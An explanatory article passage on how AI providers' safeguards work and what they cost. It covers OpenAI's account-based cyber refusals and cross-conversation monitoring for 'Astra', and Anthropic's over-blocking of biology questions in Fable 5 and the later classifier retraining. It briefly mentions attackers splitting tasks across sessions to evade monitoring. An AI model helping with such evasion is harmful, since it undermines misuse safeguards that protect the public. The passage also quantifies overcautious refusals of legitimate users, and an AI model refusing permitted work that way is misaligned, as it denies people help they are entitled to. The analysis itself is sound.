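Some real systems now adjust their defences to the user as well as the request. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests and extended its monitoring to cover more context. It also made Astra's safeguards better at taking several conversations into account. If an attacker stays on one account, this should make it harder to split a task across sessions, as the criminals in the Talos logs did. OpenAI has not published how much time these measures add to an attack.

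### What legitimate users pay

The same safeguards also refuse some legitimate requests, and these refusals may be concentrated in a few subjects, so the average rate can understate the effect on some users. A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but if all the refusals fell on the 1% of requests that concerned biology, one biology request in 20 would be refused. Both Anthropic studies found signs of this concentration. The 2025 classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

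In an extreme case, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company's tests indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that was not available elsewhere. Harmless and dangerous work can also look alike. For example, researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom.

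Someone who asked Fable 5 about a blood test could therefore get an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people, but said that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Releasing it without them let programmers and other users have Fable 5 sooner, though it inconvenienced people with biology questions the most.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. On August 7, it announced that the change had reduced switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 should now give users more help with symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks.

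Anthropic could therefore have avoided much of the earlier blocking by drawing the boundary more carefully. The effect on security is less clear. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no jailbreak success rates or expert hours from before and after the change. It also doesn't say how many harmless questions were blocked at the start, so readers can't use the 85% figure to work out how many are still blocked.

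Professional biologists gained the least. Fable 5 still routes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To serve these users, the company is turning to vetting individuals through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Approved scientists no longer have to make every request look harmless to a classifier, but attackers then have a reason to steal their accounts.
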